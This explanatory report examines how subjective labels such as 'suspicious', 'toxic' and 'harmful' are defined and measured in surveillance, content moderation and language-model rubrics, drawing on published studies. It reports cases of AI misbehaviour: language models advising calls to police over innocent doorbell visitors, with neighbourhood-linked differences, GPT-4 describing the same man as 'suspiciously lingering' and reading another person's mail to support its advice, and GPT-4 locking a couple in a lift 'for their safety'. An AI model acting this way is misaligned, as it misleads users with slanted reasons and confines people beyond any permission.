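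GAO also examined how often 2,199 officers at 49 airports referred passengers for extra screening. Rates ranged from 0 to 26 referrals per 160 hours of work, and at least 76 officers had no part in any referral over two years. The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation than anything else GAO tested. TSA officials suggested that this was because airports have different kinds of passengers, which is plausible. Referral rates can't show whether two officers would disagree about the same passenger. Testing that requires a study in which several officers judge the same people. After six years of national use, the TSA had not yet done one, but it planned one for 2014.

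### France's list of defined events

French legislators tried to avoid judgements about people's intentions. A law of May 2023, passed for the 2024 Olympics, let the police, transport operators and municipal police analyse live video by algorithm to protect large events from terrorism and serious threats to people's safety. It banned facial recognition, and a decree limited the software to eight events:

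- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
- a person or vehicle going against the normal direction of movement
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- too high a density of people
- the start of a fire

The terms "abandoned", "sensitive" and "too high" on the list all call for judgement, although the list leaves out loitering and nervousness. The decree left much of that judgement to the operators, and the official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), describes how they exercised it. A suitcase could set off an alert after a minute with nobody beside it, even if its owner was standing just outside the picture. The national railway, SNCF, dismissed alerts for buckets and brooms but took bags, opaque rubbish sacks and gas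 bottles seriously, because staff couldn't see what was inside or because the objects were dangerous in themselves. Operators often set the density limit at more than five people per square metre, so the software reported no overcrowding at the Cannes film festival. The Paris transport operator, RATP, set the speed for a "crowd movement" so high that it had no such alerts during the Games. These settings reflect decisions about how much staff time is worth spending to avoid missing something.

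Defined events do make errors easier to analyse. The committee distinguished technical errors, where the system reported an event that didn't happen, from alerts that were correct but useless, such as one for a maintenance worker on the tracks. The table shows both for the Olympic period.

| Operator and event | Alerts | Event really present | Relevant to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, person in a forbidden zone | 1,546 | 1,222 | 11 |
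| RATP, too high a density | 346 | 305 | 1 |
| RATP, abandoned object | 193 | 42 | 2 |
| SNCF, abandoned object | 270 | 102 | 21 |

Most of the software's alerts about people in forbidden zones were correct, but fewer than 1% of those alerts mattered to staff. If the software had simply labeled every alert "suspicious", nobody could have distinguished false detections from correct ones that didn't matter to staff. Less is known about the events the software missed, because operators rarely checked the footage for them.

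Some events on the list still require guesses about causes or intentions. Police in Paris and Cannes got very poor results when using the software to detect people who had fallen, because it couldn't reliably tell them from people who had chosen to lie down, or from objects of a similar size. It also sometimes mistook people sitting still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects. The Comité d'évaluation found no discriminatory use of the system. Although the list names no kind of person, the Comité warned that an operator could still single out a group by choosing certain stations, or by watching only the stand of a stadium where younger or poorer fans sit.

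The software's alerts named the detected event but did not mark what had triggered them on the live image. RATP would have liked such a marking, while SNCF preferred not to have one so that its staff would examine the image for themselves. A marking would make mistakes easier to understand, but it could also lead staff to interpret the image as the software had.

The experiment was due to end in March 2025. According to Dumortier's *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* (2026), neither members of parliament nor the evaluation committee thought it had contributed significantly to security at the Games. The French Sénat found the results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. Legislators nevertheless extended the experiment to the end of 2027, and in 2026 the government proposed continuing it until the end of 2030. In *Amendement n° CL513*, the deputies K/Bidi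 and Faucillon (2026) opposed both this extension and a plan to cover buildings and other places open to the public. A committee adopted their amendment, but the government restored the extension with another amendment in the Assemblée nationale. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Council upheld most of the resulting law in August. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists algorithmic video surveillance among the main measures adopted.

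During a debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), one deputy objected that companies create the algorithms without real public control, and that this brings subjectivity into policing. The operators' settings support part of this complaint, although public bodies chose many of them. The problem may grow as the technology spreads to new purposes. The Assemblée nationale's *Texte adopté n° 239* (2026), a separate bill passed at first reading, concerns shopkeepers' use of automatic video analysis against theft. Theft is harder to define as a visible event than overcrowding, because a shopper who puts a bottle in her bag may still intend to pay for it.

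### Language models and doorbell cameras

A homeowner with a general-purpose model can skip the list of events and ask whether to call the police. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested this on 928 videos, each showing one person, that owners of Amazon Ring doorbell cameras had shared publicly in 2019. Two crowdworkers recorded the person's apparent gender and skin tone and chose what the person did from a set of concrete activities, such as waiting at the door or trying to open a vehicle. They disagreed on at least one question for 40% of the videos, and a third worker then decided. The researchers kept only videos with a majority answer and dropped those where the activity was "other", which probably removed some of the most ambiguous scenes.

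Researchers gave three models up to ten frames from each video and asked, in separate prompts, whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. Crowdworkers' labels implied a theft or break-in in 39% of the videos.

| Model | Yes, a crime is happening | Yes, call the police | Yes, call the police, where the labels show no crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 20% | 11.9% |
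| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 46% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12.3% | 44% | 43.0% |

GPT-4's figures exclude its refusals, which made up about 80% of its responses to the police question. All three models date from around early 2024 and are long outdated, so the rates are weak evidence of how current models behave.

Jain and colleagues call a model inconsistent if it recommends calling the police after denying that a crime is happening. That is too strict as a general rule, because people can reasonably report a suspicion before any crime has occurred. Advice that barely depends on whether a crime occurred is more worrying. In neighbourhoods where most residents weren't white, Claude recommended calling the police for 45.4% of the videos with a crime and 45.1% of those without. The researchers thought residents would be unlikely to call the police so often over innocent visits, but they did not test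 people on the same videos.

The models also disagreed with each other. GPT-4 and Gemini gave different kinds of answer for 30% of the videos, Gemini and Claude for 65%, and GPT-4 and Claude for 77%, counting "it depends" as a separate answer. Random variation explains little of this, because a model's answer changed at most 10% of the time when the same question was repeated. The models seem to respond to different features of a scene, which suggests that they differ in sense and not only in threshold. Home break-ins raised GPT-4's rate of recommending the police far more than any other activity. Gemini treated someone who left the door immediately much like a burglar, and Claude reacted about as strongly to a person waiting at the door as to a thief. However, the recorded features explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in the models' advice.

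Darker skin did not make any of the models more likely to recommend calling the police. But after adjustment for the activity, time of day and other factors, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to do so in neighbourhoods with more white residents. An audit that looked only at skin tone would have missed this difference. The prompts didn't mention the location, so the models may have responded to something in the background.

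The models also gave reasons, but these may only appear to meet the legal demand for articulable facts. Gemini's reasons included "casing the property" more often when the video came from a neighbourhood where most residents weren't white. That phrase presents the conclusion that someone is planning a burglary as if it were an observation. In one video, the crowdworkers saw a man waiting for someone to answer the door. When asked about a crime, GPT-4 described a person standing near the door and checking some papers, but when asked about the police, it described someone in the same frames "suspiciously lingering" and looking through what seemed to be another person's mail. A homeowner who read only the second answer would have taken these details as facts that supported the advice.

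## Toxicity and offensiveness in content moderation

Websites that publish readers' comments often use software to decide which ones to hide or send to a moderator. The standard research tool for scoring such comments is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. Like "suspicious", the word "toxic" both describes and condemns. Under Jigsaw's definition, whether a comment is toxic also depends on how readers react, which varies from reader to reader.

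### What Perspective measures

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, compared this definition with the scheme that Jigsaw's raters used and found that raters could label a comment "toxic" if it met either condition. Under the raters' scheme, "What a load of rubbish!" can be toxic because it is rude, even if nobody would leave over it. A polite lecture can also be toxic if it is so boring that people leave. Neither comment fits the public definition, so a website owner who relies on that definition means something different by "toxic" than the raters did.

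The part of Jigsaw's definition about leaving also treats all readers as the same. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, so such posts evidently hold some readers' attention. This suggests that a definition based on readers' reactions should specify which readers, though it doesn't quite refute Jigsaw's assumption, because someone can leave one argument and keep scrolling.

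Ratings become a score in several steps. In Jigsaw's public datasets, several raters judge each comment and the dataset records their average, so a comment that half of them call toxic gets a value near 0.5. Perspective's model learned from ratings of this kind to score new text. Jigsaw then adjusted the model's output to fit a collection in which exactly half of the comments are toxic, which is far more than on most real forums. Suppose that a score of 0.8 really does mean an 80% chance of toxicity in such a collection, or odds of 4 to 1. On a forum where 2% of comments are toxic, the odds for a comment with the same score are

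4 × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.08

which is a probability of about 7.5%. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the score doesn't correspond to how common toxicity is, how severe it is or how many raters would agree. Researchers nevertheless turned it into a yes or no with cut-offs such as 0.7, which they often left out of their papers.

Perspective also scores a text without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before it. A slur therefore gets the same score whether the writer is a stranger or a member of the targeted group who has reclaimed it. Jigsaw's own early tests showed that the model rated "I am a gay man" as toxic just because it named an identity. The company published this failure and ran a public competition to address it, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare among commercial providers. Scores can also vary by language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in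 which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

### From a moderation tool to a research standard

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. It was free and easy to use, and researchers also adopted it. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that study or use it and sorted 223 of them by purpose. In 83, researchers tested the tool itself, usually as a baseline for other classifiers. In the other 140, they used it as a measuring instrument: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and 61 to evaluate what language models write.

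When developers use the same toxicity classifier to filter training data and to grade the finished model, its mistakes become hard to notice. Perspective, for example, flags a disproportionate amount of African American English as toxic, so filtering with it removes much of that dialect from the training data. The resulting model may handle the dialect badly. A toxicity test that relies on Perspective won't reveal this, and may even score the model higher for avoiding the dialect.

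Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time without giving users version numbers or a full record of the changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of test prompts. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark. A developer who compared an old score with a new one could have reported progress when only Jigsaw's model had changed. Some retraining was reasonable, because people invent new slurs and coded insults, but without version numbers nobody could tell which definition of "toxic" a published result had used.

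Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. The company says that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. It offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Those scores will still let researchers compare new classifiers with Perspective on the same texts, but they won't be able to use it to score new texts.

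Perspective's likely successors don't settle how to define toxicity. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public data and so reflects much of Jigsaw's concept of toxicity. Newer models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy along with the text, which leaves the definition to whoever writes the policy. Hartmann and colleagues also caution that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, and closed competitors may be no better.

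### Which readers call a comment toxic

Using a single toxicity score matters more because people disagree about what is toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, people who identify as LGBTQ+ and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. They may notice threats that others miss, or they may have a lower threshold because such comments have harmed them more. Either way, the mix of raters affects what a classifier learns.

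Kumar and colleagues also found that tuning classifiers such as Perspective to individual users improved the classifiers' accuracy by 86% on average. This gain is relative and implies low initial accuracy, because a classifier that is already right more than 54% of the time could not improve by that much. One possible response is to let users set their own filters.

Dialect is a harder case, because the raters' judgements can harm the people who wrote the comments. Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders can measure how Perspective treats African American English but can't explain it, since Jigsaw did not document who the raters were. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) suggests a possible cause, based on other raters. It found that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets labelled tweets in this dialect offensive up to twice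 as often as other tweets. In an experiment, raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was probably in African American English, so some of the original labels probably came from missing context. For example, a rater who doesn't know how friends use a word with one another may take it for an insult.

Better context won't remove all the disagreement. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) compared raters' judgements with their answers to questions about politics, free speech and race. Raters who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. A difference in threshold can't explain this, because a stricter rater would mark more posts of both kinds. These raters ranked the two kinds of post differently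 from other raters, which suggests that they have different values or take "toxic" to mean something different. Averaging everyone's labels therefore mixes two standards, in proportions that depend on who signed up to rate.

### Differences between countries and within them

Nationality also affects these judgements, though much less than differences between individuals do. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions, all of whom reported being fluent in English. Each person rated 40 items, mostly comments from Jigsaw's datasets, on a five-point scale, scored here from 0 ("not offensive at all") to 4 ("extremely offensive"). Ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. The average rating was 1.19 in Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the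 region covering China and its neighbours.

With so many participants, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The researchers used a model to divide the variation in ratings among its sources, which showed how small these differences were.

| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Differences between individuals | 39.5% |
| Differences between countries | 2.9% |
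| Differences between regions | 0.7% |

Much of the remainder comes from the comments themselves, since some are plainly worse than others. A model of this kind normally gives each person one overall level, so the 39.5% mostly reflects how readily each person calls comments offensive. That looks more like a difference in threshold, or in how people use a five-point scale, than a difference in what they mean by "offensive".

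Half of the participants received a definition of "extremely offensive" language, which mentioned profanity and hurtful words intended to insult a person or group. The other half used their own. The definition reduced the differences between regions but did not remove them. Raters who received it still had to decide for themselves which words were hurtful and what the writer intended.

Davani and colleagues also asked participants about their moral values. They conclude that concern about care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding degradation) helps explain the regional differences. The effects on individual ratings were modest, so most of the variation between individuals must come from something else. Someone who scored a full point above the national average for care, on a scale from 1 to 5, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and the figure for purity was 0.05.

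In a second analysis of the same survey, *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) grouped the raters in two ways, by eight regions and by six clusters of people with similar moral values. It divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with everyone else. Six of the eight regions had a ratio significantly above 1, with the highest, 1.36, in sub-Saharan Africa. Only one of the six moral clusters did, although its ratio of 1.46 was the highest of any group. Another cluster had a ratio of 0.75, so its members agreed more with outsiders than with one another.

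Region was therefore the better guide to shared judgements, but neither grouping identified people who rate alike. Agreement within groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was low partly by design, because half of the comments came from a sample that favoured those Jigsaw's original raters had disagreed on. Comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation divided the regions even more than the comments in that sample. One linked transgender athletes to feminism, and raters in four of the eight regions found it offensive. This example is weaker evidence of a regional divide than it seems, because a region might have only three raters for a comment, and two of them would then decide its verdict.

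To find out how much of a disagreement between countries is due to the country, researchers need to know how often any two small panels would disagree. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. They collected 1,580 posts and had five people in each of five countries label every post as hate speech or not, after reading a definition and examples. Each country's label was the one most of its five annotators chose. All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Two countries agreed on 78.8% on average, from 74.0% between Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% between Australia and Britain.

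The researchers then drew panels of five at random from all the raters of a post, regardless of country, and repeated this 100,000 times. Two such panels disagreed on about 19% of the posts, compared with about 21% for national panels. The gap is statistically clear, but most of the disagreement would remain even if nationality made no difference. For the most distant pair, Singapore and South Africa, the gap was about seven percentage points. Recruitment may explain some of this, because the Singaporean raters came from a different crowdsourcing platform than all the others.

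Some disagreements between countries about what is hateful come from differences in knowledge, and others may come from differences in values. One post used a slur for Aboriginal Australians. The Australian, British and South African panels labelled it hateful, but the American and Singaporean panels didn't, perhaps because they didn't know the word. Another post, from Singapore, called the attitude of Malays "kinda sickening". The Australian and British panels labelled it hateful, but the Singaporean panel, which presumably knew the local context best, didn't. Local knowledge is a good reason to trust the Australian panel about the first post, but a weaker reason to trust the Singaporean panel about the second, because members of a majority may be used to hearing complaints about a minority. Lee and colleagues examined a sample of the disagreements and cited sarcasm most often as the reason,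 followed by raters' personal views on divisive topics.

GPT-4, now an old model, matched the American labels on 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean labels on 74.7%. Adding "in Singapore" to the question did not help. The model seems to have applied roughly the same standard whichever country the researchers named.

Memes show a similar pattern. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2025) translated 300 memes for *Multi3Hate* so people in five countries could judge each one in their own language. Pairs of countries agreed on 74% of the memes on average, and the United States and India agreed on only 67%. Both figures are lower than the corresponding ones for English posts, although the two studies used different countries and material. Models that read images and text together matched the American labels best, even when the memes were in another country's main language.

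### What a majority vote hides

Researchers usually report how often a classifier matches the majority label. If six of ten readers find a comment toxic and four don't, a classifier that labels it "toxic" is counted as correct. If every comment on a site divided readers this way, a classifier could have a measured accuracy of 100% and still disagree with 40% of readers on each comment.

Some of those four raters may have made a slip, and it would be unfair to count that against the classifier. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to separate slips from settled opinions. The method estimates how consistently a rater would answer if asked about the same comment again, uses this to estimate each rater's stable opinion, and then compares the classifier's prediction with those opinions instead of the majority label.

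A simplified version of the calculation shows the idea. Let s be the share of raters whose stable opinion is that a comment is toxic, and suppose that each rater gives the opposite answer by mistake with probability p. The observed share of "toxic" answers is then

q = s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p

and solving for s gives

s = (q − p) / (1 − 2p)

Asking raters the same question twice gives an estimate of the slip rate p. If they contradict their own earlier answer 18% of the time, then 2p(1 − p) = 0.18 and p is 0.1. For a comment that 70% of raters called toxic, the share s whose settled view is that it is toxic is then 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Removing the slips moves the estimate a little towards agreement, but a quarter of the raters still have a settled view that the comment is not toxic, so no single answer could match more than 75% of them.

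On a comment toxicity task, the researchers' full method lowered a classifier's measured performance from 0.95 to 0.73. These figures are areas under the ROC curve, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic example above a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the classifier lost about half of its apparent advantage over guessing. A better model trained on the same majority labels would recover little of the loss, because much of it comes from giving one answer to people who want different ones.

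The correction depends on how well researchers can estimate raters' consistency. It also gives equal weight to every stable opinion, including that of a rater who consistently calls African American English toxic out of prejudice. The corrected figure is a good guide to how many people will think the system is wrong, but developers can't use it to decide which of them to satisfy.

### Adjectives as concepts

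A toxicity score gives a moderator no reasons. Some newer classifiers give reasons as named concepts, but most of these names are as value-laden as "toxic". *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) presents a concept bottleneck model for recognising hate speech and counter speech (replies that oppose hate speech). Its concepts are adjectives such as "degrading", "hostile", "respectful" and "sexist". Social scientists drew up the list from research on hate speech and then added to it.

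The system scores automatically how well each adjective fits a given comment. It prompts a small version of Llama, an open language model, with the question of whether the adjective describes the text, and uses the probability that the first word of the answer would be "yes" as the concept score. A small network then learns which adjectives matter for each comment and predicts a category such as "hate speech" from the weighted scores. A moderator who wants reasons gives up little accuracy by using this system. Across five datasets, it averaged 0.685 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, compared with 0.713 for the best conventional model the researchers tested.

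It is less clear whether the reasons are good. One comment told someone that they had plainly never ridden a certain stretch of Chicago's red line. The ten most relevant adjectives for it included "condescending", which seems fair, but also "impious" and "exclusionary". In another example, "sexist" was among the reasons for classing a comment as hate speech, although the word fitted the post that the comment was answering. Fifteen of the researchers' colleagues rated the adjectives shown for examples of counter speech, and judged 42% relevant, 30% possibly relevant and 28% irrelevant. For replies that used humour or asked a question, they judged over 40% irrelevant. None of these colleagues had worked on the research, but the study did not test moderators or targets of hate speech.

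Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues normally give Llama only the adjective, but in one test they added a definition of each adjective, written by another language model. The new scores correlated with the old ones at only about 0.6, so the definitions considerably changed how Llama interpreted the adjectives. Yet the accuracy measure barely moved on a set of German posts, from 0.781 to 0.778, though it fell from 0.739 to 0.702 on a set of YouTube comments. At least for the German posts, two rather different interpretations of words like "degrading" gave almost equally good predictions. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the adjectives mean what a moderator would take them to mean.

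Telling Llama to answer as a content moderator, a sociologist or a linguist made much less difference. Scores from different roles correlated at about 0.9 on average. The scores therefore reflect Llama's own use of "hostile" rather than a moderator's, even when it is told to answer as one.

### Names added after training

Concepts can also be named after a model has learned them, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) add small modules to the layers of a language model, each of which reduces its layer's activations to 40 numbers. The model has to predict toxicity from these numbers. It is trained on about 1.4 million comments from a Jigsaw dataset, which are labeled for toxicity and for types of toxicity such as insults and threats, but not for finer concepts. After training, the researchers collect the phrases that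 activate each number most strongly. Two language models propose names for the number, and a third chooses one.

The model does use these numbers. When Ranjbar and colleagues removed those that most supported a correct "toxic" verdict, the predicted probability fell by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.003 when they removed as many at random. This result would be the same even if all the names were wrong. The researchers also had an automated auditor compare 100 of the names with the phrases behind them, and it found 62% fully supported. The auditor's three passes agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47), and no people took part in the audit.

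The words that a moderator sees in these systems therefore come from different places.

| What the moderator sees | Who chose the word | What determines the score |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective's "toxicity" | Jigsaw | A model trained on ratings by people whom Jigsaw has not described |
| An adjective such as "degrading" | Social scientists | Llama's answer when asked whether the word fits |
| A name added after training | Language models | A number that helps to predict the Jigsaw raters' labels |

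In the last case, the name may not match what the number measures, because raters' labels shaped the number, while the name is a language model's guess about what the resulting phrases have in common. Correcting the name would not change the raters' standard, which is also open to dispute. The toxicity model gave "What a load of rubbish!" a score of 0.93, which counts as an error because the dataset labels the comment non-toxic. Yet Jigsaw's scheme allowed raters to call a comment toxic for rudeness alone, and some readers would agree with the high score.

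Ranjbar and colleagues also tried to make the model less sensitive to mentions of identity, the problem behind Perspective's early score for "I am a gay man". They learned a set of weights that reduce some of the model's internal numbers, without using the names. Swapping one identity for another then changed the model's internal toxicity score about half as much as before, and accuracy fell slightly.

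A moderator has to rely on the numbers' names, some of which are badly misleading. One number's name included "Anti-Muslim sentiment", but the phrases that activated it were mostly crude sexual language. Mentions of identity appeared mainly among the phrases that pushed it in the opposite direction. A moderator who saw that name beside a comment could conclude that the writer had attacked Muslims when the model had responded mostly to obscenity.

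## Harmfulness in language model rubrics and specifications

Developers use rubrics to grade a language model's replies and specifications to state how it should behave. Both rely on the word "harmful". People and models disagree about what counts as harmful, as they do about what counts as toxic. Disagreements about "harmful" are harder to diagnose because the word can stand for at least four questions, and a single reply can get a different answer to each.

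### Four questions behind one rubric item

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has drunk three pints and asks whether he can drive home. The chatbot replies that a man of his weight is probably under the legal limit, and he drives home safely. A rater then has to answer the rubric item "Is the response harmful?"

| What "harmful" might mean | Answer for this reply | What would change the answer |
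|---|---|---|
| Setback: the reply left someone worse off than they would otherwise have been | No | A crash on the way home |
| Offence: the reply upset or disgusted someone | No, if only the driver read it | A reader whose child died in a drink-driving accident |
| Risk: the reply made a setback more likely | Yes | Good evidence that he would have driven anyway |
| Breach: the reply broke a written policy | No, if the policy bans only instructions for crimes | A rule against estimating anyone's blood alcohol |

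Two raters who give different answers here may agree about every fact and differ only in what they mean by "harmful", with one thinking of risk and the other of the policy.

Raters usually see a reply before anyone has acted on it, so they have to estimate the risk of a setback rather than observe one. To judge offence, they have to imagine a reader. A breach seems easier to judge because the rater has both the reply and the policy, and this is a large part of the appeal of written policies. But if a policy bans "harmful content" without further explanation, the rater still has to answer the other three questions.

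### Who finds a generated image harmful

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, measured how far judgements of harm depend on the person judging. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 text prompts, each paired with an image that a model generated from it. The pairs come from a public challenge in which participants looked for innocent-seeming prompts that produce unsafe images. Some of the images are sexually explicit or violent, and 450 of the pairs concern bias, such as a stereotyped picture of "a group of typical scientists".

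The researchers recruited raters evenly from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. After they excluded careless raters, 637 people remained. Each rated about 50 pairs, which gave every pair roughly 32 ratings. Raters scored how harmful or offensive they found the image, and how harmful or offensive they thought other people would find it, on a scale from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful).

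| Raters | Average score, "to you" | Average score, "to others" |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

The groups differed more about their own reactions than about other people's. The probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a white rater was 0.57 on the personal question and 0.53 on the question about others, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probabilities that a woman would give a higher score than a man were 0.55 and 0.52, respectively. Age by itself made almost no difference (0.503 for the youngest raters against the oldest).

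Every group also thought that other people would find the images more harmful than its own members did. The raters' personal scores averaged about 0.96 and their guesses about others averaged 1.28, so the guesses were too high if they were meant to describe the average person. Some raters may overestimate how easily people take offence. Others may reasonably have read the question as asking whether anyone at all would object.

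Raters agreed little overall, with a reliability of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. To see which groups had a shared view, Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders, the same ratio used in the study of offensiveness in 21 countries. The ratio was highest for the youngest Black raters (about 1.4) and Black raters aged 28 to 43 (about 1.3), and was close to 1 for most other groups.

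These differences can change the outcome of a safety test that uses only a few raters. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, and counted the images that the first panel would usually flag and the second would usually pass. The count was between 24 and 28 of the 450 bias images for each of the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups. That is about 6% of a set that the researchers had chosen to be contentious.

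The reliability figure depends on the choice of images. Five raters trained in a safety policy had already judged each image, and Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to images that had split opinion, so agreement on a more ordinary set would be higher. All the raters lived in the United States or Britain and had opted in to studies with harmful content, which probably excluded some of the people whom such images upset most. The ethnic label "East Asian" also includes people who described themselves as Middle Eastern, and "South Asian" includes Southeast Asians.

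The phrase "harmful or offensive" in the questions causes a further problem because it merges two of the four senses. A rater who gives a crude picture a 3 may mean that it disgusts her or that it could do damage. The "to you" score records how harmful or offensive she personally found the image, not whether it harmed her.

### Whether a higher score means a worse image

A developer who trains a model on such scores assumes that an image with a 3 is worse than one with a 2. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, tested this assumption for each group in DIVE. Nobody can observe an image's true severity, so they needed a reference label of safe or unsafe for each image. For each score, they calculated the share of images labeled unsafe. If the share rises from 20% at a score of 1 to 40% at 2 and 70% at 3, images that the group scores higher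 are more likely to be labeled unsafe. If it stays at 40%, the differences between scores of 1, 2 and 3 carry no information about severity as the reference defines it. A second measure shows how well a group's scores separate the images labeled unsafe from those labeled safe.

Mishra and colleagues compared ratings against two references, and the choice of reference changed which groups seemed to rate badly. Latinx and East Asian groups had the weakest step-by-step relationship with the verdicts of raters trained in the policy, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups did. Black groups came last on both measures when the reference was the judgement of the other crowd raters. The researchers suggest that the crowd as a whole may miss kinds of severity that historically marginalised groups perceive, and that the written guidelines may cover these better.

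They found a similar pattern in the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected. Higher scores from raters who considered religion important, or who identified as LGBTQ+, corresponded less closely to what the other raters considered severe. Raters aged 18 to 24 agreed most closely with the other raters, possibly because they knew the slang.

A low result therefore means that a group's scores fit a particular reference poorly. It doesn't show that the group rated carelessly, and the measures can't explain the difference. Mishra and colleagues warn developers not to use the measures to exclude groups, but they do recommend selecting the most responsive raters within each group. This carries a smaller risk of the same kind, because the members who best fit the guidelines may be those whose idea of harm is closest to that of the people who wrote them.

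The method also assumes that severity is a single quantity. It can handle several kinds of severity if raters score each one separately, but DIVE's raters gave one score for harm and offence together. A group that cares more about insult than gore could look unresponsive only because the reference weights the two differently.

### How a judge model applies a written rule

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have a judge model apply the rubric. A program puts the rubric, the conversation and a list of permitted verdicts into a prompt. The judge model usually writes its reasoning and then a verdict, which the program extracts and counts. Unless the prompt defines "harm", the judge model relies on whatever use of the word it learned in training. Its verdict can also change between runs because models generate text with some randomness.

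Some systems also use a model's verdicts about harm to train the next model. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model picks which of two replies better follows a written principle, and training then makes the new model more likely to produce replies like the preferred one. The judging model's interpretation of "harm" therefore shapes the new model's behaviour, even though nobody wrote that interpretation down.

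*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much the interpretation of a rule can matter. GPT-4 was told that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. A couple who seemed not to know about a deadly epidemic and a lockdown asked to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their safety. When told later that time had passed, it let them out, on the grounds that holding them any longer risked doing more harm than good. The text of the law did not change, but GPT-4 at first considered only the risk of infection and later counted confinement as a harm too.

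### How often judge models disagree

He and colleagues later measured such differences with 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Five open models judged whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. That share was above 85% for two rules, one about a right to equality and fair treatment and the other about desiring only humanity's benefit.

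Unanimity among five judges is hard to reach. If each judge departed from a shared verdict on a random 13% of cases, all five would agree on only about half of the cases (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). For 85% of cases to lack consensus, each judge would have to depart on about 32% of them, which is hard to explain as occasional slips.

The rules' form probably accounts for part of the disagreement. Anthropic wrote them for choosing the better of two replies, and He and colleagues turned them into absolute requirements. A judge can compare two cover letters for their concern for humanity and call it a tie. But if a single letter "must indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the judge has to decide whether one that doesn't mention humanity breaks the rule.

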